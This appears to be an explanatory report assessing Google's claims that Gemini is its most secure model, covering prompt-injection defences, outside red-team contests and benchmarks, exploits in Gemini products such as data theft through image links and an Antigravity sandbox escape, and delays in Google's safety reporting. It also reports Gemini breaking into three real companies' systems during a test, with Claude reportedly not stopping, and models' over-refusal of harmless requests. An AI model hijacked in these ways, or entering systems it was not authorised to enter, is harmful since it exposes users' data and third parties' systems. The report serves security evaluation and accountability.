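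Classifiers detect malicious instructions in emails and files and remove them before Gemini answers. Google trained the classifiers using a catalogue of attacks, many of which came from outside researchers through its vulnerability reward programme. Google was still rolling out the classifiers in June 2025. It also surrounds the retrieved content with reminders to keep to the user's task, a technique it calls "security thought reinforcement".

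The next layer deals with links and images. An attacker can tell a model to include in its answer an image whose web address contains the user's private data. When the user's device loads the image, the data reaches the attacker's server. Gemini prevents this by not displaying images from external addresses. It also removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service classifies as suspicious.

Gemini asks the user to confirm some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event. Unlike the other layers, this one can protect the user after the model has been fooled. But users may click "yes" without reading, particularly if Gemini asks often. The last layer notifies users when Google has stopped an attack and explains what happened, which helps them later but does not itself prevent attacks.

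Google noted in the post that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That figure is about ordinary malicious email, and Google did not offer it as a success rate against prompt injection. An email can hijack Gemini without containing malware or text meant to trick a human reader.

Google later extended the approach to its browser. In a post on Chrome's security, Google accepted that a model which reads untrusted web pages is inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. Chrome uses a model trained on known attacks, together with spotlighting, the method that adaptive attacks had weakened in the 2025 experiments. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, is less exposed to the attacker's text and checks whether each action serves the user before it reaches the browser. This reflects a lesson from the earlier work, that a second model helps if a persistent attacker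 can manipulate the first.

Layers of defence help most when they fail for different reasons. If three defences each let through 10% of attacks independently, only 0.1% get past all three. But if all three rely on language models with similar weaknesses, an attack that gets past one may get past the others, and the share that gets past all three could be close to 10%. This is why rules that do not depend on a model's judgement, such as the refusal to load external images, are valuable.

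By April 2026 Google was describing defence against indirect prompt injection as permanent work. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026), who works on security for Google's generative AI, wrote that it is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". Gavish described a cycle in which Google collects new attacks from its own staff, automated red teaming, paid outside researchers and public reports. Google reproduces and catalogues each attack, then uses a tool called Simula to generate variants for training and testing its defences.

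Google can adjust fixed rules quickly through a central policy system, for instance to block a specific attack already in circulation. Retraining a classifier or the model takes longer. This is sensible engineering, but adaptive attackers get around quick fixes for known attacks, so much depends on how closely the variants match future attacks.

Google measures a defence by running simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with the defence switched on and then off. This tests the whole product, which is closer to what a user needs to know than the white paper's test of the model. Gavish gave no success rates from these tests. The only percentage in the post is a 75% increase in synthetic data generation, which doesn't measure how well the defences work. The simulations also use the synthetic attack data. Google DeepMind's 2025 warning about fixed attacks applies to them too, unless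 the attacks adapt to the defence under test.

### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 Argon

The launch post for Gemini 3 gave no success rate to compare with the 30.8% to 63.8% that Google measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google's safety and security report for Gemini 4 Argon summarizes its prompt-injection results. In the passage Zvi quotes, Google says Argon resisted attacks "in most test scenarios". Zvi took the results to cover injections from all sources, which would be broader than the 2025 email test.

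The measure is also different. The 2025 figure is the share of 500 conversations in which one attack succeeded in one scenario. "Most test scenarios" refers to the number of scenarios, and would be true if Argon had resisted in 51% of them or in 99%. The comparison model has changed too, from Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Readers therefore can't use the summary results to extend the earlier table or to work out how much harder Argon is to hijack than Gemini 2.5 Pro was.

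Google had reasons to change its tests. Models now use more tools and work for longer without supervision, and a test with two email tools would miss many of the new risks. A developer that keeps its old test also risks training models to pass it. But Google could have run the 2025 test alongside the new ones and published one more row of results. Results from the same test for every model would be the most direct evidence for its claim that each model is more secure than the last.

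The Argon report's section on adversarial robustness doesn't fill the gap. It is about jailbreaks aimed at cyberattacks or at chemical and biological harm.

### How far the results reach

The 2025 experiments are good evidence for the limited claim that newer Gemini models are much better at resisting the theft of private data through email. Google tested old and new models with strong adaptive attacks and published the success rates, including the embarrassing ones. Many security claims in the industry have less evidence behind them. The unflattering results also make the favourable ones more believable, since a company that wanted only to advertise would probably have left out a 63.8% success rate against its flagship.

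The experiments are much weaker evidence that Gemini is secure in general. They measured how often attacks stole passport numbers, which does not show how often an attacker could get Gemini to delete files, buy something or plant a false statement in a summary. Someone might also find an attack text that Google's search missed, so every figure in the table is a lower limit on what the best possible attacker with the same access could achieve.

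The table also includes only Gemini models, so it cannot be used to compare Google with its competitors. An outside test, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), later found that indirect attacks succeeded 60.0% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 40.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

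## Tests and breaches reported by people outside Google

Outside testers have compared Gemini with its rivals several times since Google first made the "most secure" claim, and Gemini has usually done worse than Anthropic's Claude. The same tests provide the best independent evidence that Gemini 3 was harder to hijack than Gemini 2.5.

### A contest with 464 attackers

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran a three-week contest in which members of the public tried to hijack 13 models through indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people, of which 8,648 succeeded. The attack success rate was highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts, and lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of about 12,000.

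In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took a harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those attempts also met the conditions on the final answer. Attackers found at least one working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, compared with 13 for Opus 4.5.

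Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst when it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Attackers succeeded 16.2% of the time, compared with 8.9% when the model used tools such as email. Without the computer tasks, it would still have come last, but by a much smaller margin.

Google had said Gemini 2.5 Pro was more vulnerable to attack than 2.5 Flash partly because it was more capable. The contest's results across developers give that explanation little support. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of difficult science questions, yet attackers succeeded against it only 4.8% of the time. Anthropic's most capable model in the contest was also its most resistant. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training mattered more than its capability.

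Anthropic had an interest in this result. It proposed the contest and commented on the design and the paper. The co-authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but nobody from Google. UK AISI and several AI developers sponsored the contest. NIST, the US standards agency, says its Center for AI Standards and Innovation contributed to the method of analysis.

The design limited a sponsor's influence on the results. Participants saw the models under random false names, so they could not single out Gemini, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. Most models ran with step-by-step reasoning off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with it on. That may have helped Gemini, since Kimi K2 resisted replayed attacks somewhat better with reasoning than without it.

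The 8.5% does not estimate what happens to ordinary users, because attackers could read the conversation before writing their text and knew which action they had to trigger. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off the filters they normally use with their models.

### Gemini 3 against Gemini 2.5

After the contest, Gray Swan replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and against Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

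This comparison favours the newer model, because the collection included attacks developed on Gemini 2.5 Pro but none developed on Gemini 3 Pro. But that can't explain the whole difference. Gray Swan took at most nine attacks per model for each of 41 scenarios, so no more than 369 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If all 369 worked on that model again and we exclude them, about 36% of the remaining attacks would still have worked on it, compared with at most 19% on Gemini 3 Pro.

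These results support Google's November 2025 claim that Gemini 3 resisted prompt injection better than its predecessors, though only for a fixed list of attacks.

The same attacks had a 2.5% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, even though people had developed 44 of them on that model. Gemini 3 Pro could therefore be Google's most secure model yet and still be about six times as likely as Claude Opus 4.5 to follow one of these injections.

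### The comparisons Anthropic published

Anthropic had already published less favourable results for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the month Google released it. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 included results from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a collection of attacks known to work on several models. Gray Swan measured how often an attacker succeeded within one, ten and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for Opus 4.5, and "as high as 92 percent" for models like Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

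The 92% is hard to use as a figure for Gemini because The Decoder did not specify which of the two models reached it. The article also does not say which of Anthropic's two charts the figures came from, the one for indirect injections or the one that added direct attacks and jailbreaks. The result for Claude is clearer. An attacker with 100 attempts got through the best model more than half the time.

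A company that publishes its rivals' scores chooses the benchmark and decides whether to publish the results. If Claude had lost, Anthropic could have left the chart out, and few readers would have noticed. Scores also depend on the setting tested. VentureBeat pointed out that Anthropic's results for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, differed by an order of magnitude between settings such as coding and web browsing.

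Anthropic later retired the benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a successor with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, built with Gray Swan, the British and American government institutes and other developers. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company.

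Anthropic included Gemini 3.1 Pro in the chart but warned that the model's results were "not directly comparable", because it was one of the models people had targeted when developing the attacks. The warning weakens a comparison that would have favored Anthropic, which makes the rest of the chart somewhat more credible. Anthropic also tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the public versions of rival models may have had some.

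Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) soon reproduced these figures from Anthropic's paragraph of results, which omits the warning about Gemini and the difference in safeguards. The post reported no new test, but added that prompt injection cannot be prevented in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

### Rankings that change with the task

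Test results are less consistent on how Gemini compares with OpenAI's models than on how it compares with Claude. In Gray Swan's contest, OpenAI's GPT-5 models resisted attacks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. But in a set of legal tasks on *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, indirect attacks succeeded 56.3% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, 66.2% against GPT-5.2, and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6. One of the most effective attacks on Gemini made it suppress a judge's documented conflict of interest.

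Each of these models ran inside its own developer's software for building agents, so the rates reflect both the model and the software. A low rate can also result from a model's limited abilities. In the DTap results, only 30.9% of the attacks succeeded against OSS-120B, a weaker open model, because it could not keep enough text in view and missed some of the injected instructions.

*INFUSE*, a benchmark published in October 2026, tested 19 models and found that attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, one of Google's small, cheap models, had the highest rate, at 41.9%.

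Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, succeeded 8.4% of the time on INFUSE. But the share of users' tasks that Haiku completed fell from 75.0% without attacks to 52.6% under attack, so an attacker who fails to steal anything may still stop it from doing its job. A comparison that reports only successful attacks leaves out this drop, and would also leave out any similar drop for Gemini.

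Tests of harmful requests have a similar problem. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from Cisco's security researchers, tested closed models with single messages and with longer conversations, and the models ranked differently under the two methods. A developer could truthfully quote whichever ranking suited it. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial reason to publicise weaknesses in other companies' models.

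The Gray Swan and DTap results predate Gemini 4 Argon, so they can't confirm or refute Google's claim that Argon is its most resilient model against indirect prompt injection.

### Flaws in products people were using

Researchers have also hijacked Gemini in products already on sale. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (August 2025) demonstrated attacks on Gemini-powered assistants that began with an email or a calendar invitation. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes one demonstration in which the attack led to live video of the victim. The researchers shared their work with Google.

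The researchers wanted to disprove the belief that attacks on such products require inside access, expensive hardware or expertise in machine learning. Their invitations showed that an attacker can succeed without these advantages. The results complement Google's experiments, in which the attacker was a program that could make thousands of trials. But the study describes the state of these products "as of early 2025", so some of the attacks may predate the training that Google credited for Gemini 2.5's security.

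An invitation can reach a user's calendar without the user doing anything. Gavish, writing about Gemini in Google Workspace, acknowledged that an injection may work without any direct input from the user. Careful habits therefore give users limited protection, and they have to rely mostly on Google's defences.

The security company Tenable found three more flaws, which it described in *The Trifecta*. They affected Gemini's search personalisation, its browsing tool and Cloud Assist, an assistant for Google Cloud customers. An attacker could have obtained a user's saved information and location. Tenable reported that the flaws had been "remediated".

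Vulnerabilities in Antigravity, Google's AI-powered code editor, have been more serious than those that let an attacker reach a user's messages through an email assistant, because a code editor can run commands on the user's computer. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* described five vulnerabilities in 2025, some of which let an attacker steal data or run commands remotely. Google had built Antigravity on code it licensed from another product, Windsurf, for about $2.4 billion. The researcher had reported flaws to Windsurf in May 2025, before the deal, and found that Antigravity still had them. Google began publicly listing the known issues after researchers reported them.

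Publishing a list of flaws warns users but doesn't fix them. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* showed that a malicious web page could make Gemini steal a programmer's credentials and source code through the editor. PromptArmor complained that Google's approach was to include a disclaimer about the risks.

In April 2026, CyberScoop reported that Pillar Security had found another vulnerability in Antigravity. Google's highest security setting, which isolates commands and restricts network access, did not prevent the attack. An entry from that month in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Google's Antigravity AI IDE Patched* (2026), appears to concern the same flaw. According to its AI-generated summary, an attacker could escape the isolated environment and run code, and Google patched the flaw after the disclosure.

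None of these discoveries provides an attack success rate, because researchers need only one working attack to publish and seldom report how many failed. The number of published flaws also depends on how many people are looking. If researchers published ten flaws in Gemini and two in a competitor's assistant, that might only mean that five times as many of them had examined Gemini, which has a very large user base and is made by a company that pays for reports of flaws.

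The phrase "most secure yet" only compares Gemini with its predecessors, so the flaws do not contradict it either. Some of the flaws also had more to do with Antigravity's code than with Gemini. But a customer would have been wrong to take the phrase as an assurance of safety.

### Three companies entered during a test

On 18 September 2026, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had broken into the systems of three real companies during a test in May. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reported that Irregular, a firm that evaluates the security of AI models, had run the test around a fictional company. Through human error, the company's name matched a real internet domain. Some test environments also had internet access that Irregular had not intended to provide.

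In one run, Gemini tried passwords until it got into a protected system. In two others, it found login details in public repositories and used them. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model believed the websites were part of the authorised test. According to Google, Gemini stopped once it determined that the companies were real, and it caused no damage. Google notified the companies, and Irregular said it had fixed the known problems.

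In this incident, Gemini carried out the hacking task it had been given, but against the wrong targets. Nobody had hidden instructions in its data or tricked it into serving an attacker. The "most secure" claims concern what others can do to Gemini, and a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection could have acted the same way.

The incident does provide some evidence about Gemini's capabilities and its care in using them. Google did not consider it a case of misalignment, which is reasonable given that Gemini misunderstood its boundaries and stopped when it noticed. But it noticed only after it had entered the systems, which is less reassuring. A more cautious model would have checked who owned a website before guessing its password.

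Google did not disclose the break-ins until The Wall Street Journal reported them. Google detected them in July, about two months after the test, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported that Google said it did not need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. Irregular said it had informed all the affected AI developers in late July.

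OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents connected with Irregular's tests. ETV Bharat reported that Claude, unlike Gemini, had not stopped after identifying that it was inside real companies' systems. This comparison favours Google, but it rests on a handful of incidents, and the account of Gemini stopping comes from Google.

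## What was published about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and when

Google had been slow to publish safety information long before the break-ins. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, then published a model card 22 days after the release and the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities 34 days after the release. By then people had been using the model free of charge for a month.

### Twelve weeks of documents

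At launch, Google offered the experimental version to developers in AI Studio, its website for trying out models, and to people who paid for Gemini Advanced. Four days later, it opened the model to free users. The Gemini team wrote in a post that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap" (reproduced in Android Authority, 2025).

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What Google did |
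|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Released the experimental version to developers and paying subscribers |
| 29 March | 4 | Opened it to free users |
| 4 April | 10 | Began a public preview with billing |
| 16 April | 22 | Published the model card |
| 28 April | 34 | Added results of tests for dangerous capabilities |
| 6 May | 42 | Released a new preview version |
| 9 May | 45 | Updated the card to cover the new version |
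| 17 June | 84 | Released the stable version and published the technical report |

The 28 April date comes from TIME, and the stable release date comes from Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Business customers had a slightly different schedule. Google Cloud dates its experimental version to 28 March and its public preview to 9 April, a week before the model card was published.

After a long wait at the start, when outsiders knew least about the model, Google published the later documents much faster. Kilpatrick (2025) wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that Google had released the 6 May version "a couple of weeks early" so that developers could have it sooner. Google still published the updated card within three days. The technical report has the same date as the stable release, which fits Google's April promise.

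### The "experimental" explanation

On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the model had undergone "pre-release testing" and that model cards were "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn reported a week later that none had appeared.

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no safety report because it was an "experimental" release, according to TIME. She said such a release was meant to make the model available in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. She added that Google had already run safety tests on the model and would publish a model card with the results at the production launch.

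Doshi's account explains why Google thought it could wait to publish a card, but it doesn't identify anything that prevented Google from publishing one. It can be reasonable to wait, since a card for an unfinished model may soon be out of date. But Google had opened the model to all its free users five days earlier, a group TIME put in the hundreds of millions, so it's hard to call the release limited. And if Google had already run the tests, it had results to publish.

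The dates also fit the explanation poorly. Google began the paid preview the day after Doshi spoke and published the card 12 days later. That was late if "production launch" meant the preview, but two months early if it meant general availability.

Google also published the model card for Gemini 2.0 Flash late, and the "experimental" label cannot explain that delay because the model was already generally available. Promptfoo's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Security Report* dates the general release to 5 February 2025. Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025), which labels the model "GA" for general availability, is dated 15 April, 69 days later. Gemini 2.0 Flash therefore still had no card when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one.

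Google published the two cards on consecutive days, about a week after Fortune reported that one was missing. The company seems to have been clearing a backlog under pressure, although it never said so.

### The April card, section by section

Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, described the model card as six pages long, while TIME counted eight pages. The copy dated 16 April has a cover and seven numbered pages, the last of which contains only the end of a list. That makes eight pages in total, or six without the cover and the nearly empty last page, so the two outlets were probably describing the same document.

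Google described the model's inputs, outputs and general design on the first page. The second page covered the training data, in broad categories such as "publicly-available web-documents", and the chips and software used for training. The next two pages covered capability, with scores on 12 benchmarks and a comparison with five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. After that, half a page covered intended uses and general limitations, such as a tendency to make things up.

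The safety section began halfway down page five and filled just under two pages, about a quarter of the card. Google listed five types of testing, along with reviews by an internal council that decided on releases. It gave figures only for the automated tests it ran during and after training. It wrote that the model had shown "low violation rates" and had improved on Gemini 1.5 in tests by staff outside the development team. It reported no results from human red teaming, automated red teaming or the Frontier Safety Framework tests.

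Google named over-refusal and tone as the main safety limitations of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model sometimes declined harmless requests, and its refusals could sound "preachy".

The card also had no figures on indirect prompt injection. Google said that its automated red teaming covered "safety and security considerations", but did not report how often attacks succeeded. The card included results on competition mathematics, but a business could not use it to judge how easily a stranger could hijack the model once it was connected to staff email.

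### Did the card mention the Frontier Safety Framework?

Gülen (2025) reported in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that experts had found no mention of the Frontier Safety Framework. But the copy dated 16 April lists "Frontier Safety Framework evaluations" among its tests and links to the policy.

The experts may have overlooked one entry in a list, or their complaint about missing results may have been retold as "no mention". Google could also have added the line after the experts read the card, without changing the date, but this is less likely. The Gemini 2.0 Flash card, dated a day earlier, has the same line in the same place, so it was probably standard wording at the time.

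The criticism was therefore probably wrong if taken literally, but its main point holds up. Google said it had run the tests but left out the results, so nobody outside the company had anything to check.

### What a fall of 3.6 points means

The five safety figures in the April card were all changes from Gemini 1.5 Pro 002, an earlier-generation model. Google described them as absolute changes, meaning percentage points. Violations of Google's content policies fell by 3.6% in text, 2.1% in tests across several languages, and 4.2% in answers about images. Tone improved by 5.7%, and following instructions while remaining safe improved by 12.6%.

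Google could report "-3.6%" for two very different results. Suppose it ran 10,000 test prompts. If the old model broke the rules on 4% of them and the new one on 0.4%, the number of bad answers fell from 400 to 40, a 90% drop. If the rates were 40% and 36.4%, the number fell from 4,000 to 3,640, a 9% drop. Of the two new models, only the first might be suitable for a school.

The drop is hard to interpret without the old model's starting rate, which Google did not publish. A reader can infer only that the old model broke the rules on at least 3.6% of the text prompts, since a rate can't fall below zero.

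Three weeks later, Google recalculated the changes for the same March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, again compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro 002.

| Test | Change in the 16 April card | Change in the 9 May card |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety violations | -3.6 points | -7.0 points |
| Multilingual safety violations | -2.1 points | -2.14 points |
| Image-to-text safety violations | -4.2 points | -0.8 points |
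| Tone of refusals | +5.7 points | +5.7 points |
| Following instructions safely | +12.6 points | +4.3 points |

The reported improvement in text safety almost doubled, while the improvement for images shrank by about four fifths. Google said it had improved its tests, including the automatic grader, and warned that the new results were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Neither version gives base rates, so a reader can't tell whether the old figures were inaccurate or the new prompts were different.

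Comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1.5 Pro skips the 2.0 models, which Google's June technical report called "substantially safer" than the 1.5 models but too quick to refuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore have been worse than its immediate predecessor and still shown improvements in every row.

Google did publish some actual rates in that report. It had other Gemini models try to draw forbidden answers out of each model. Violations of the policy on dangerous content fell by almost half, from 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 24.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates come from deliberate attacks, so they don't predict how often ordinary users would see such answers.

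Google DeepMind has continued to report only changes. Its 2026 model card *Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports that text violations fell by 3.9% compared with Gemini 3 Flash, again as an absolute change.

### The critics

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the April card "meager" and saw it as part of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". According to Kahn and Nolan, he said its gaps might mean that Google had not finished its safety tests before the release, or even by the time it published the card. He said Google might instead have finished the tests but adopted a policy of withholding the results until all its users had the model.

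The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the dates, because free users had been able to use the model since 29 March. Google's monthly summary, *The latest AI news we announced in March*, described the model as "available to all Gemini users".

Bankston also worried about Google's plan to publish a full report only "once per model family". Developers adapt models for particular jobs, such as coding or cybersecurity, and an adapted version may behave very differently from the original. Google partly addressed this concern in May, when it updated the card for a version that was better at coding.

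Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thought the card contained too little and came too late for anyone to verify that Google was keeping its public commitments. Gülen reports that Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, said Google had last published results of dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. If so, Google had published no such results for about ten months, during which it released the Gemini 2.0 generation.

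Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute objected to the order of events, telling Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, which said it had tested the model before release. But a regulator or an independent body can check such a statement about a car, and in April 2025 the public had only Google's statement to rely on.

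### What Google added on 28 April

TIME described the addition as a 17-page document, but that is probably the length of the whole card. The 9 May version has 17 numbered pages, and its material on dangerous capabilities fills the last ten. The addition was still longer than the original card.

The 9 May version contains the test results for the March model, with some corrections and notes on the newer preview. Google concluded that the model had not reached any Critical Capability Level. But it had reached an alert threshold for helping people carry out cyber attacks.

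A model reaches this level if it cuts the cost of serious attacks to a tenth or less. Google judged that a revised model might reach it within months, and said it was putting a response plan in place, with more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards.

This was the most important safety finding about the model, and the public could not read it until at least 34 days after the release. It is also somewhat at odds with the April card, in which Google presented preachy refusals as a main limitation. However, the warning system seems to have worked as Google intended, because the model crossed the early warning threshold but stayed below the dangerous one.

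The cyber results show why Google thought there was still a margin. In one set of tests, the model had to break into simulated servers and retrieve hidden information. It solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google rated the easy challenges at the level of a college student and the hard ones at the level of an experienced professional. On a newer and more realistic set, the model solved 4 of 12 hard challenges.

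Experts judged the model's answers to open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The answers had become more detailed and accurate, but the model did not consistently get a user past the hardest steps. Google had no open-ended test of its own for chemical weapons and left chemistry to outside testers it did not name.

Google had no dedicated test for one of the two levels for automating AI research. In the card's text, it answered "likely no" on whether the model had reached that level, but in the summary table it wrote "CCL not reached". The card also put the model's average performance at 10–30% of a human expert's, while the table gave an average score of 0.73 on a scale that Google had set using a good human solution. Google had recalculated the score for the May version and apparently left the older description in place.

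The fourth area was deceptive alignment, which here meant the ability to evade oversight. The model passed two of five stealth tests and two of 11 tests of whether it understood its own situation well enough to exploit it.

Google gave no dates for its tests in either version, so the cards don't settle whether Bankston was right that it had released the model before finishing them. In the April card, Google listed the framework tests among activities "held prior to release". In the May version, it wrote only that it had "conducted" its evaluations, and moved the framework tests into their own section. It also explained that tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a Critical Capability Level. That reasoning would have allowed Google to release the new model before it finished testing. But the change in wording may be ordinary editing, and "release"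 may have meant the April preview.

### The June technical report

The technical report of 17 June covered both the Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models. It came more than four months after the general release of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

It showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had become better at hacking since March. On what appears to be the same set of realistic challenges, the newer version solved six of the 12 hard ones, up from four. Google still found that the model had not reached any Critical Capability Level.

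The report was also the first of these documents to include attack success rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 84 days after the release and 28 days after the security claim. Google identified the models in the report by their stable version names, so the rates may not describe the version people were using in March.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash

In mid-April, Gemini 2.5 Flash had no report either, and a Google spokesperson told reporters that one was "coming soon". Its results, published later, were worse than those of Gemini 2.0 Flash on automated content tests. The Gemini 2.0 Flash card had reported a 1.5-point increase in violations for images compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google called that increase "a small regression".

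According to the technical report, Google trained the 2.5 models to refuse fewer harmless requests because the 2.0 models had refused too many. In tests with automated attackers, violations of the dangerous-content policy rose from 25.2% for 2.0 Flash to 26.9% for 2.5 Flash, while unhelpful answers fell from 8.1% to 6.6%. That looks like a small loss of safety in exchange for a small gain in usefulness. Because these rates come from a different test, they can't be used as the missing base rates for the larger increases in the content tests.

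Google deserves some credit for publishing the Flash results, which were bound to draw negative coverage. Publishing them also makes it harder to argue that the company withheld the Gemini 2.5 Pro figures because they were bad. The Pro figures in the April card were all improvements, and Google could have published them on launch day with little harm to its reputation.

### What other developers did

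Late or missing safety reports were common in 2025. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February and published its safety report 22 days later, according to TIME. Google also took 22 days to publish its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In April, OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The card for Meta's Llama 4, which Kahn and Nolan compared with Google's in length and detail, drew similar complaints.

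xAI did worse than Google. It released Grok 4 in July and had still published no safety report when TIME covered the UK parliamentarians' accusation against Google on 29 August.

These cases make Google's delay look ordinary for the industry, but they don't show that it was unavoidable. OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models on 16 April, the same day Google published its card, and published a technical safety report by the next day. Google also could not use OpenAI's excuse for GPT-4.1, because it had introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as its "most intelligent AI model".

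## The UK parliamentarians' letter and whether Google broke its commitments

Google's late documents became a political issue in Britain largely through PauseAI, an activist group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. On a web page from before the end of June 2025, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the group accused Google of violating the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges the company had signed at the AI Seoul Summit. PauseAI also invited supporters to a protest on 30 June, which it expected to be its largest so far, with more than 100 people. Two months later, its British branch published an open letter to Demis Hassabis signed by dozens of parliamentarians.

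### Who signed the letter and what they asked for

PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) is dated 29 August. TIME, which saw the letter before publication, counted 60 parliamentarians among the signatories. PauseAI UK's page now lists 63, from more than ten parties: 14 MPs, 22 members of the House of Lords (two of them bishops), and 27 members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Northern Ireland and Wales. They include Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, and Gerry Carroll of the socialist party People Before Profit. Among the best known are Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights.

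PauseAI volunteers had emailed their own MPs to ask for signatures, as many campaigns do. The 63 politicians who signed were therefore willing to back the complaint, but had not necessarily all studied Google's model card. The 14 MPs among them made up about 2% of the House of Commons.

The signatories accused Google DeepMind of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments. They wrote that it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a safety evaluation report, and that a month later it had published only a "minimal" model card with no substantive detail about external evaluations. They added that Google had refused to confirm to journalists whether government bodies such as UK AISI had taken part in the testing.

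The complaint about the card was a little unfair, since Google published it after 22 days, not a month. By the end of August, Google had also published its results on dangerous capabilities and a long technical report, and the signatories mentioned neither. PauseAI listed these later documents in its background paper for the letter, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, and objected that Google had not named its outside testers in any of them.

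The signatories ended the letter with three demands. They wanted Google to define deployment to include any publicly accessible model, and to set a specific timeline for the safety reports of all future models. They also wanted it to state, for each release, which government agencies and independent testers took part in testing, and exactly when.

Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was also worried about other companies but had focused on Google because it was close by. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

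### What Google had promised

Sixteen companies agreed to the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, the summit's opening day. The UK government's press release from that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists "Google / Google DeepMind" among them. It quotes Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel, as saying the commitments would help establish "important best practices". TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, mistakenly date the summit to February 2024. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also gives the May date.

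Google had made similar promises to the US government ten months earlier, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The Seoul wording in the table comes from the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

| Promise | Operative words | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, opening text | "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations", and suitable and unsuitable uses | None given |
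| Seoul, paragraph I | "Assess the risks posed by their frontier models or systems" | "including before deploying that model or system" |
| Seoul, paragraph VII | "Provide public transparency on the implementation" of paragraphs I to VI | None given |
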